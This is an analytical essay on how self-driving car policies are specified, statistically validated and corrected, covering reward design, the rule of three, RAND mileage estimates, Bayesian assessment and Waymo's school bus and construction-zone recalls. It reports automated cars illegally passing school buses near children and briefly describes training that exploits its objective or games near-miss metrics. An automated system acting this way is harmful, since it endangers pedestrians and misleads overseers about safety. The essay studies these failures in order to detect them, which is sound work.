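In his UC Berkeley dissertation, *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, Gilbert (2021) argues that developing self-driving cars is much closer to politics than to driving. He rejects the assumption that there is an underlying definition of good driving for engineers to discover and encode. Roads connect people to work, shops and one another, and a new kind of vehicle changes those connections. Like the first cars, automated ones will lead to new ways of using roads that nobody can fully anticipate. A training objective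 written beforehand is therefore based on patterns of road use that the cars themselves will change.

Gilbert takes from Aristotle the idea that politics organises the relations between human activities so that people can live well. By this definition, deciding how long a fleet should wait for pedestrians is political, because it affects who can cross the road and how easily. Gilbert therefore wants designers, transport planners and public utilities commissions to keep deliberating about these choices as the cars change the streets. He thinks it would be a mistake to ask engineers to formalise fairness or safety before this deliberation.

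The best reply to Gilbert is that politics can set the objective and engineers can then encode it. Knox and colleagues, who were not answering Gilbert, describe two ways to do this. Designers can treat a regulator's decisions as the preferences that a reward function has to match, or they can express every outcome in money, using values that governments already apply. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020.

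In the earlier school bus example, waiting takes 45 seconds, which is worth 25 cents at $20 an hour. Waiting is worthwhile if passing carries more than a one in 46 million chance of killing a child (11.6 million / 0.25). With ten people in the queue, the threshold is one in 4.6 million. The calculation is useful because anyone can see and challenge its assumptions. However, it makes a child's safety depend on the length of the queue, which the law on school buses does not allow. Somebody has to decide whether the law or the calculation takes priority.

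The reply is convincing for a large part of the objective. No public consultation is needed to establish that a crash is worse than staying parked, and seven research teams got that wrong for technical reasons. Gilbert is more persuasive about stop signs and waiting times, where even competent engineers can't satisfy one group without making another worse off. He also has an answer to the idea of settling such questions once. If pedestrians learn that the cars always yield, more of them may step out, and a waiting time that suited everyone in the first year may block the street in the third. A legislature or regulator would then have to revisit its decision, but legislatures already do this with speed limits.

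### What evidence would settle the question

A developer could publish how its final reward scores pairs of drives where almost everyone agrees which is better, such as waiting for a school bus and driving past it. It could also publish the indifference points for an auditor to compare with the risk a regulator accepts. Knox and colleagues note that their checks work on learned rewards as well as handwritten ones, so a developer that scores drives with a large neural network could do this too.

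Engineers could check whether training exploits the objective by tracking a second measure that training never uses, such as traffic violations in a separate simulator or the judgments of new raters. The objective is probably a good guide as long as the reward and the second measure improve together. If the second measure starts to get worse while the reward keeps rising, more training does harm.

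Several people should rate each scene, including pedestrians, cyclists and parents as well as experts, and developers should publish how the ratings differed. Two independent teams could also each design a reward from the same written description of good driving. If one team's car edges past double-parked vans near a school and the other's waits, the description left that choice open, and the public authority responsible for the road could decide what the cars should do before either goes into service.

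## Whether a standard can be tested before the policy changes again

Even if a public authority decided exactly what a car must do beside a stopped school bus, and every developer accepted the decision, someone would still have to show that a particular version of the driving policy complies. By a short calculation, this would take far more driving for the rarest harms than one version is likely to do before the next replaces it.

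### Three divided by the tolerated rate

Let p be the highest failure rate the standard tolerates, per mile or per encounter. If a policy fails at exactly that rate, and each failure is independent of the others, its chance of getting through n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

For 95 percent confidence, n must be large enough that a policy this bad would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = 2.996, so

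n ≈ 3 / p.

If the standard allows one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters with stopped school buses, a version needs about 30,000 encounters without one to show that it complies. Engineers routinely use this "rule of three". Topan, Anand and colleagues, in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, explain that a target of one failure in 20,000 hours requires about 60,000 hours of error-free driving. The test driving also has to resemble the driving customers will do. A record made mostly on motorways proves little about city junctions, nor would 30,000 encounters at the same dozen bus stops prove much about the rest of a city.

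Policies that meet the standard often fail this test. A policy with half the allowed failure rate has a 22 percent chance (e^(−1.5)) of driving the required distance without a failure, and one with a tenth of the allowed rate has a 74 percent chance.

Testing the standard also requires detecting failures. Illegal passes usually leave no crash report, and if the company's software flags only nine in ten of them, the number of apparently clean encounters required rises from 30,000 to about 33,000. The logs also need to separate needless stops from illegal passes. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that records that don't distinguish between types of failure can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

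### The RAND totals, and which of them Waymo has passed

Nidhi Kalra, who later co-wrote RAND's study of the cost of waiting, applied this arithmetic to US roads with Susan Paddock. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used human rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to support three different claims:

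| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one (no events at all) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The measured rate is accurate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The test in the last row has a 20 percent chance of missing a real improvement. Showing an improvement of only 5 percent in the death rate would take 215 billion miles of driving.

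Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, more than any of the requirements for injuries and crashes. The lowest requirement for deaths is 275 million miles, which Waymo has probably passed since. But that requirement applies only if nobody died in the crashes counted. With one death it rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 580 million. Waymo is still far from meeting the requirements that run into billions of miles.

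Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls the 400-year figure "just silly", since 100,000 cars driving for an hour on 250 days a year would need only 14 years. He is right that fleet size matters. Jones was answering a defence of the RAND study by Lorenzo Strigini of City St George's, University of London, who points out a different weakness, that the calculation assumes the car and its surroundings never change. Strigini accepts that this assumption is normally false but still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic.

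### What one version can show in six weeks

If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets a new version of its policy every six weeks (both figures are illustrative), each version drives 24 million miles. That is less than a tenth of the 275 million miles without a death needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a version's death rate is no higher than the human one. If nobody dies in those 24 million miles, the company can claim with the same confidence only that the version's death rate is no more than about 11 times the human one.

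The company could reach 275 million miles by keeping the same version for 69 weeks, but it would have to leave known faults uncorrected all that time. It could instead finish in six weeks by expanding the fleet more than elevenfold, but it would then be testing the version on the public. If the version were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, an average of about three people would die during the test.

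More common harms are easier to test. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 0.21 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would show that a version does no worse. The fleet drives that far in under four weeks, and a version with Waymo's overall record would have roughly an 85 percent chance of doing so without such a crash. A regulator could therefore ask for this evidence about every version. The test would not reveal that a version was twice as dangerous as the one before, because at such low rates both would probably have no serious crashes.

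The school bus standard falls in between. If a car meets a stopped bus once every 5,000 miles, the fleet has 800 encounters a week, or 4,800 per version. If the fleet handles all of them correctly, the record supports a claim of at most one failure in 1,600 encounters, well short of one in 10,000. Koopman warns that each software update, equipment change or expansion into new areas can make past crash data less predictive. Whether testing is feasible therefore depends heavily on how much of the earlier record a company can carry over to its new version.

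### Starting from what engineers already believe

The rule of three ignores everything a company knows before its cars start driving. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but it usually requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires less. An assessor states only what they can defend, such as being 90 percent sure that the car has reached its engineering goal. Of all the sets of probabilities consistent with that statement, the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the car.

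In the simplest case, this leaves two possibilities. Either the car only just meets the goal ε, with probability θ, or its failure rate is only just above the required limit p. The second is the most pessimistic alternative because a car that barely misses the standard is the hardest kind of bad car to catch. After n clean miles, the odds that the car meets the standard are

θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n).

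For 95 percent confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it. An assessor who is 90 percent sure that the goal has been met starts with odds of 9 to 1, and 69 million miles without a death raise them to 19 to 1. An assessor who is only 10 percent sure starts at 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles, far more than RAND's 275 million.

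Most of the confidence in the first case comes from the initial 90 percent belief. A car with exactly the human death rate would have a 47 percent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so driving that far without one is weak evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial belief could come from simulation, from experience with similar systems, or from a simple backup system with a design that engineers can verify.

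Models of the whole car could also help. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk of an accident from how often hazards arise and how often the perception system or the driving policy mishandles them. Developers can use such a model long before they have a road record. But the published version includes only hazards that require braking and assumes accidents are between four-wheeled vehicles, so it would not cover a child beside a school bus.

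With only this starting belief, the method cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, no matter how many miles are driven without a death. Once deaths occur, it can require far more driving than the classical test. In one example with 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles instead of 5 billion.

### When miles from an earlier version count

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a new version of the policy. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, which was just enough to meet the standard, and the assessor believes with probability φ that the new version is no worse. The new version then needs this much clean driving of its own:

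| Confidence that the update did no harm (φ) | Further clean miles | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | About 5 weeks |
| 80% | 170 million | About 10 months |

With φ at 99 percent, the fleet can finish the required driving within a version's six-week life. At 80 percent, the fleet must drive more than it did for the original version, because the assessor is no longer 90 percent sure that the car meets the engineering goal and believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

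A company would find it hard to use its release history to justify 99 percent confidence that an update isn't harmful. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 updates without a harmful one to show that fewer than one in 100 makes the policy more dangerous. At one update every six weeks, that would take almost 35 years. The company would also have to know which updates had been harmful, and it usually couldn't tell whether an update had increased deaths. It therefore needs other grounds for its confidence, such as tests designed to find regressions.

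A very long clean record for the old version can count against the new one. If the old version drives billions of miles without a death, it was probably very safe. But the assessor has said only that the new version is probably no worse, and a version that safe is easy to fall short of. As clean miles accumulate, the calculation gives more weight to the possibility that the old version was very safe and the new one isn't.

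*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes this effect with the stronger assumption that the new version is no worse with probability φ, whatever the old version's true failure rate. Confidence in the new version then rises steadily with the old version's clean miles, but those miles alone cannot raise it above φ. If φ is 90 percent, the new version still needs about 69 million clean miles of its own to reach 95 percent confidence, even if the old version's clean record is endless.

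This assumption suits a car whose only change is an added independent safety monitor, because it should fail only in situations where it failed before. The assumption is much harder to defend for a retrained policy, which may fail in situations the old policy handled.

Moving an unchanged car to new conditions is easier to analyse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through a winter and will now drive through a summer, when difficult scenarios fall from 14 percent of the total to 9. In this example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 clean summer ones. Added to 200 clean summer scenarios, the 1,000 winter ones raise confidence from 84 to 90 percent, and further winter driving adds little. A company that counted every winter scenario in full would claim about eight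 times as much evidence from them as this method allows.

### A short clean record rules out the worst faults

A few thousand miles without an accident show almost nothing about the rate of deaths, but they can all but rule out a disastrous version. Strigini (2025) gives an example from aviation. Suppose 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have at most a one in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, while the other 10 percent have a one in 100 chance. A passenger who knows nothing more about a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight, nearly all of it from the bad models. But a bad model has only about a 0.004 percent chance of completing 1,000 flights safely, so once a model has done so, a passenger can be almost certain that it is a good one.

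This is a strong argument for releasing new versions in stages. A policy that illegally passes one school bus in 100 has a 95 percent chance of doing so at least once in 300 encounters, which the illustrative fleet would have in under three days. A small group of cars would take longer to reach 300 encounters but would illegally pass fewer buses each day before the company could react. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a mathematical way to manage such a rollout, keeping the risk acceptable at first and using safe operation to justify expanding.

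### What simulation adds

A simulator could run 30,000 school bus encounters overnight for every new version, which removes the shortage of encounters. The results apply to real roads only if the simulator reproduces whatever makes the policy fail. If the simulated sun never washes out the bus's lights, a policy that fails in low sun will still pass.

Engineers can check a simulator against real driving, but the rule of three applies to that check too. To show that the simulator wrongly passes the policy in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, they need about 30,000 real encounters in which the simulated and real results agree. If the simulator stays the same and later versions of the policy drive in a broadly similar way, engineers may be able to reuse these comparisons and avoid a great deal of road testing.

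Topan and colleagues describe one such check. Engineers rerun a recorded drive in simulation with the same vehicle, software and sensor inputs. Any difference from what happened on the road measures the simulator's error. Topan and colleagues advise repeating the check throughout development, since both the simulator and the car's software change. NVIDIA sells simulation tools, so it has an interest in persuading developers that simulation evidence can be good enough, but the check is sound.

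When a new version of the policy does something the recorded car did not, the simulator has to predict how other people would have reacted, and engineers can't check that prediction against the recording. Judging an intervention is difficult for the same reason. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without it, and the result depends on their model.

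Zhao and others argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) that scenario-based testing needs a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop and for estimating the remaining risk. Without a measured error for the simulator, nobody can say how much more a million clean simulated encounters prove than 4,800 real ones.

### Counting near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so enough of them can occur in weeks for a single version. But they predict crashes only if the ratio between the two stays roughly constant, and retraining can change that ratio.

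A policy might have one serious crash for every 1,000 near misses. Engineers retrain it to keep longer gaps, and near misses fall by half. But the new version fails to recognise some rare object, so it has one serious crash for every 400 near misses. The company would report a 50 percent improvement even though serious crashes had risen by 25 percent. The risk of a misleading result is greater if near misses are part of the training reward, because training can then reduce near misses without making the policy safer.

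Disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the software, have a similar problem. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted models of how software improves to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. Zhao and colleagues concluded in a 2020 paper that forecasts from such models help a company plan its testing but should not be the direct basis for safety decisions.

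### When another week of testing is no longer worth it

Software engineers have a theory of when to stop testing. In 1980, Kazuhira Okumoto and Amrit Goel proposed releasing a program once a further week of testing would cost more than it saved. Their model starts with an expected number of hidden faults, a, and assumes that testers find a constant share b of the remaining ones per week. After T weeks, they will have found

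a(1 − e^(−bT))

faults, leaving ae^(−bT). Let L be the extra loss if a fault comes to light in service instead of in testing, and c the cost of a week's testing. Testing should continue as long as the faults found each week save more than c. The two are equal when

L × a × b × e^(−bT) = c, or T = (1/b) × ln(abL / c).

If abL is less than c from the beginning, the program should go out immediately.

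Suppose a new driving policy has 100 faults, testers find 5 percent of the remaining ones each week, and a week of testing costs $250,000. If each fault that reaches the road causes an extra loss of $500,000, the best time to release is after 46 weeks, with about ten faults left. Another week of testing would then find half a fault on average and save about $250,000, which is what the week costs.

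Someone who puts the loss at $5 million per fault would test for 92 weeks and release with about one fault left. The two people agree about the software and its testing, yet their release dates are 46 weeks apart. Supporters of early release would add another cost, the injuries that the cars could have prevented during each week of delay. If those are worth $2.25 million, a week of testing costs $2.5 million, and the answers change again:

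| Loss per fault on the road | A week costs $250,000 | A week costs $2.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 46 weeks | Release now |
| $5 million | 92 weeks | 46 weeks |

The rule gives a definite answer in every case, so part of the disagreement about when a policy is ready is about losses, and more test miles will not resolve it. People who reject a single total can add a separate condition. Okumoto and Goel themselves considered a minimum reliability as well as cost, with release on the later of the two dates. Koopman's thresholds could work the same way.

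The model fits a learned policy less well than ordinary software. It assumes that testers remove faults without creating new ones. Later models allow for imperfect repairs, but if each retraining introduced as many faults as it removed, the total would never fall. The earlier model also treats all faults as equally easy to find, whereas testing tends to find the common ones first. A company that extrapolated from its early progress would expect to find the remaining faults sooner than it would, and would underestimate how many were left at release.

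### Evidence that would settle the question

Developers could publish miles, encounters and failures separately for each version, so outsiders could see how much evidence supports the one now on the road. They could also keep some cars on the old version for a few weeks and run both on the same streets at the same hours. This would reveal large differences in common events such as hard braking, but not in deaths.

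The most useful evidence about simulation would be a record of how accurate its predictions were. Before each release, a developer could give a regulator the failure rates it expects in particular situations, then compare them with the actual rates. If the predictions stayed accurate through 30 releases, including versions that drove quite differently from their predecessors, sceptics would have good reason to accept simulated encounters in place of many real ones. If serious faults kept appearing in situations where the simulator had predicted none, developers would have to slow their updates or limit each new version to a small fleet until it had its own driving record.

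None of this would directly measure the death rate of a version that drives 24 million miles. A regulator can require each version to have a clean record on serious injuries, and can set the losses or thresholds that determine how much testing is enough. But a rule requiring every version to prove its death rate on the road before release would be impossible to meet, however safe the cars were.

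## Whether corrections hold after release

Developers cannot prove everything about a driving policy before release, so they rely on finding and correcting faults in service. The convergence guarantee covers only the objective and situations used in training, so it does not ensure that a particular correction will work on the road. The best-documented test so far is Waymo's attempt to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses.

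### Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove on along its other side. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. The agency had only one media report, but Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so it thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

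Waymo cars had also passed school buses illegally in Austin. The city's school district had cameras on all of its buses, but none of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo car. The district reviewed its footage only because of the Atlanta case, and found violations going back to the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

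Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter the district's lawyers sent to Waymo on 20 November, counts 19 violations, or about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

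### A fault that arrived with an update

Waymo gave its explanation in December, in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have long had a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off to clear the road.

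This regression was hard to foresee because the fault came from the combination of the feature and the new prediction method. The feature had caused no such behaviour before the release, and the new method may well have been better in most traffic.

In October Waymo's engineers noticed that their cars were passing school buses more often, and found the cause. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule, and finished eight weeks after the first event it knows of. The corrected software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus, the kind of change a developer would make by reordering a rulebook. On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall the software on 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. Waymo reported no collisions.

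In its letter of 20 November, the district concluded that the update was not working, because five of the 19 violations came after Waymo offered reassurance in a letter of 5 November. But FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 to 14 November, so the cars involved may still have had the old software.

A more serious problem is that Waymo's cars probably passed school buses illegally for more than one reason, and the recall describes only one. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault it had found, the earliest from 25 September. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by mid-November, so Waymo's diagnosis doesn't cover at least seven of them. Some happened in August, weeks before the faulty release reached most of the fleet. However, Waymo says the update also included other improvements around school buses.

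### After the fix

On 1 December a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus while students were boarding. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* quotes the district's police chief as saying that the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. Four days later, Waymo announced its recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and would not suspend service around schools.

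In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo spent four hours there with two cars. "Another two or three violations" followed, the district's transport director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo may not yet have released any software trained on the recordings, so these violations don't show that the session failed. Waymo called the session data collection and said its performance had shown "material improvement" since the software update, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

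By mid-January the district's count had risen to 24, though Education Week (2026) gives 23. Five more violations in about eight weeks is a lower rate than before, but those weeks include the winter holidays. If buses ran in only five or six of them, the old rate would have produced about eight violations, with roughly a one in five chance of five or fewer. The Austin figures from that winter therefore don't show whether the violation rate really improved.

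### A wrong answer from a remote helper

One of the January violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo car approaching a bus from the front on 12 January, in clear daylight. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and three others then passed the bus. The car sent a question to Waymo's remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

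The policy was unsure and did what most people would want, and the agent made the mistake. Further training on school buses would not make agents more accurate, although it could make the car ask for help less often. Suppose a car asks for help in one of every 20 encounters with a stopped bus, and agents wrongly clear it to go in one of every 100 requests. Even if the policy makes no mistakes, the service will illegally pass one bus in 2,000, which is five times a limit of one in 10,000.

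Waymo could also require a second agent to agree before the car passes anything that might be a school bus, or let agents confirm a reason to stop but never overrule one. Either rule would cause more needless waiting. A regulator assessing only the driving policy could exclude this incident, but a parent in Austin would reasonably count it against the service.

### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether the November 2025 update was an adequate remedy. The agency said it had identified "a large number" of reported incidents, most of them after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

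A recall query is an inquiry, not a finding that the remedy failed. NHTSA has not published the total. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, reports that the filing lists eight citations from Austin and that the overall count is confidential.

The public figures alone don't account for that majority. If NHTSA counted all 19 of Austin's early violations, it must have at least 20 from after the fix, but Austin had reported only five by mid-January. The others must have happened later or come from another source, perhaps Waymo's own records. NHTSA also defines an incident more broadly than a citation. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (NHTSA, 2025) includes passing a bus that is only beginning to extend its stop arm.

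The claim about citations comes from Waymo itself, but it would be strong evidence if correct. Austin's schools were open for about 20 weeks between April and early November. At 1.5 violations a week, the district's cameras would have recorded about 30. If they recorded none, and the cars met buses about as often as before, the rate has almost certainly fallen by at least 90 percent. However, the cars may not have met buses as often. *Austin leaders urge drivers to be cautious as school starts* (Aldis, 2026) reports that the district began the new school year in August with high-school students catching their buses at hub stops, so the buses may now stop less often.

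NHTSA and Waymo could both be right, because most of the later incidents may have happened before March or led to no citation. In that case, the November update was not enough, but later changes may have been.

### Telling a failed correction from more exposure or better detection

The number of incidents that anyone records is, on average,

E × f × d,

where E is the number of encounters with stopped school buses, f the share in which the car passes illegally, and d the share of those passes that somebody detects. A successful correction lowers f, but the published counts reflect all three.

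Suppose NHTSA had counted 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after it. If the cars met twice as many stopped buses in the second period, and the share of passes detected rose from 50 to 90 percent, NHTSA would have counted 20 × 2 × 1.8, or 72, incidents with an unchanged policy. A count of 30 would then mean the failure rate had fallen by 58 percent.

Both kinds of change are likely here. NHTSA noted that Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and Waymo's total was 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. That averages well over three million miles a week, compared with two million a week in October 2025. Detection improved when Austin began looking for Waymo cars in its footage, although searching old recordings also raises the count from before the fix. A city without cameras on its buses may still miss nearly every violation.

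Each explanation would leave a different pattern in Waymo's logs:

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| The correction failed | Updated cars still move off because they judge that they are blocking the bus |
| The correction worked but other faults remain | Incidents with that cause stop, while others continue |
| More exposure | Incidents rise in step with encounters |
| Better detection | Reported incidents rise, but one search method applied to all the logs finds a steady rate |
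| Remote staff make mistakes | Incidents follow wrong answers to the car's questions |

NHTSA asked for most of this information on 3 December 2025. It wanted the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, the software version in each incident, how Waymo first learned of the incident, and when the car had requested remote help. It also asked for a brief account of the decisions that led to each possible violation. The agency may already be able to distinguish between these explanations, but the public can't.

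The school bus cases also show that a count of violations is hard to interpret without a comparison. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the district installed them on all 519 buses. If a tenth of Waymo's two million weekly miles were in Austin, its 1.5 violations a week even before the fix would have come to 7.5 per million miles, about half the national estimate of 14 for human drivers.

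### Keeping the cars away instead

A developer can stop a policy from failing in a particular situation without retraining it, by narrowing the operating domain so that the cars no longer go where the situation arises. Waymo did this twice in 2026.

On 20 April an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down but did not stop. The same day, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when flooding was likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. The company was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May, and NHTSA described the restrictions as an interim remedy.

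These limits depend on predicting where the danger will be. In May, Waymo's cars ran into flash flooding in Atlanta, and one reportedly needed recovery, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Those cars may have been on slower roads that the restrictions did not cover. Waymo responded by pausing service in the whole city, a much broader limit.

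As in the school bus case, the first correction for construction zones dealt with only part of the problem. In six events on 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo attributes these events to the cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Better information about closures would not necessarily correct either fault.

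Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it may be in one. The restriction protected people for about five weeks while the engineers worked on the policy.

Waymo told Fox Business that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. Thirteen bad events in 38 days would be about one in 29,000 passages. But most of those zones are probably on ordinary streets, and all 13 events happened on freeways, where the failure rate must have been higher. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë*, an Albanian news report, states that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in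 November 2026 because its cars had entered closed work zones. This is a single secondhand report that doesn't date the incidents, but if it is accurate and the incidents happened after June, the second correction was not enough either.

Austin's school district was asking for the same kind of remedy. School buses run on a timetable, so they are easier to plan around than flash floods. But the hours the district listed add up to just over eight a day, a third of the time Waymo could otherwise operate on school days. Restricting Waymo only on streets with scheduled bus stops would have reduced service much less.

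Any such restriction leaves more of the driving to people, but so did the restrictions for floods and freeways, where Waymo accepted the loss of service while it worked on a fix. One difference is that Waymo believed it had already corrected the school bus fault by the time the district wrote, though the violation on 1 December was a reason to reconsider.

Restricting the domain works immediately and cannot introduce a regression, but it leaves the fault in the policy. It also removes one source of evidence that a correction works, since cars that never drive near school buses can't build up a record of stopping for them. The company would have to collect evidence through staged tests or with a human driver at the wheel.

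### Why a correction may not carry over

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights. Training on a situation s changes the weights by −η∇L(s), where L is the loss in that situation and η the size of the step. Let π(s′) be one output of the policy, such as how hard it brakes, in some other situation s′. That output changes by roughly

−η ∇π(s′) · ∇L(s).

The product is large if the network treats the two situations as similar, and close to zero if it treats them as unrelated. Engineers correcting how a policy responds to school buses want a large effect for every stopped bus with its lights flashing and none for parked buses. But which situations the network treats as similar depends on its earlier training, and may not match the distinctions in the law.

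With too few examples, a correction may not generalize. Seven buses with flashing lights, all recorded in one parking lot on one afternoon, share the same background, pavement and daylight. A policy trained on them can reduce its loss by relying on any of these, and may then fail to respond to flashing lights on a wet street at dusk. More varied examples help because the flashing lights become the only thing they have in common.

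Regressions are the opposite problem, in which a correction also changes behaviour it was not meant to change. Engineers can look for them by rerunning old tests on each new version, but this only catches regressions in behaviour that somebody thought to test. Catching the one in Waymo's August release would have required a test of whether the car stayed stopped for a school bus for a long time, because the car would have passed a test that ended once it stopped.

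The environment also changes after the correction, so one that works perfectly on data from one autumn may be out of date by the next. Children who board school buses in daylight in August may be boarding in the dark by December. Districts buy new buses and move stops, and the company expands to cities with different laws.

### Editing only part of a policy

*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, November 2026) proposes a way to correct part of a driving policy without disturbing the rest. It sorts the situations a car can be in into three groups. In the first, the original policy will drive safely forever if left alone. In the second, the original policy will eventually crash, but a different policy could return the car safely to the first group. In the third, no available policy can return the car safely to the first group.

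Their method leaves the original policy, π, frozen and adds a correction, δ:

π_edited(s) = π(s) + g(s)δ(s).

The gate g(s) is 1 in the second group, which Guan and Li call recoverable, and 0 otherwise. Suppose another car runs a red light and forces the autonomous vehicle into a position the original policy can't handle. The gate opens, the correction steers the vehicle back to a situation the original policy can manage, and the gate closes. Wherever the gate is 0, the edited policy's output is identical to the original's, so the edit cannot cause a regression there.

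The method finds the first group by starting with every situation that is safe at that moment and repeatedly removing those from which the policy leads to danger. It then trains the correction to return the car to this group as quickly as possible. In simulations of 1,708 urban scenarios, the edited policy had 48 percent fewer safety incidents than the original and largely kept its driving performance.

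The reduction is useful, but about half the incidents remained, and nobody has yet shown the same result on a road. The guarantee also assumes the method assigns each situation to the correct group. In practice, neural networks estimate the group, and if an estimate is wrong, the gate may stay closed when it should open.

Guan and Li define safety as never colliding, so their gate would also stay closed when a car illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anybody, and the fault would remain. Engineers could add illegal passes to the list of unsafe outcomes, but they would have to know about the fault first. Optimists hope that retraining a policy to wait for school buses will also teach it to wait for trams. The edit gives up that benefit because it leaves other situations untouched.

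### Testing what training held fixed

Another November study, *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026), examines how developers check that a policy works. It tested a program that performs a J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives away forwards. The program had succeeded 90.11 percent of the time in the conditions used to develop it, which were dry asphalt and a single starting state.

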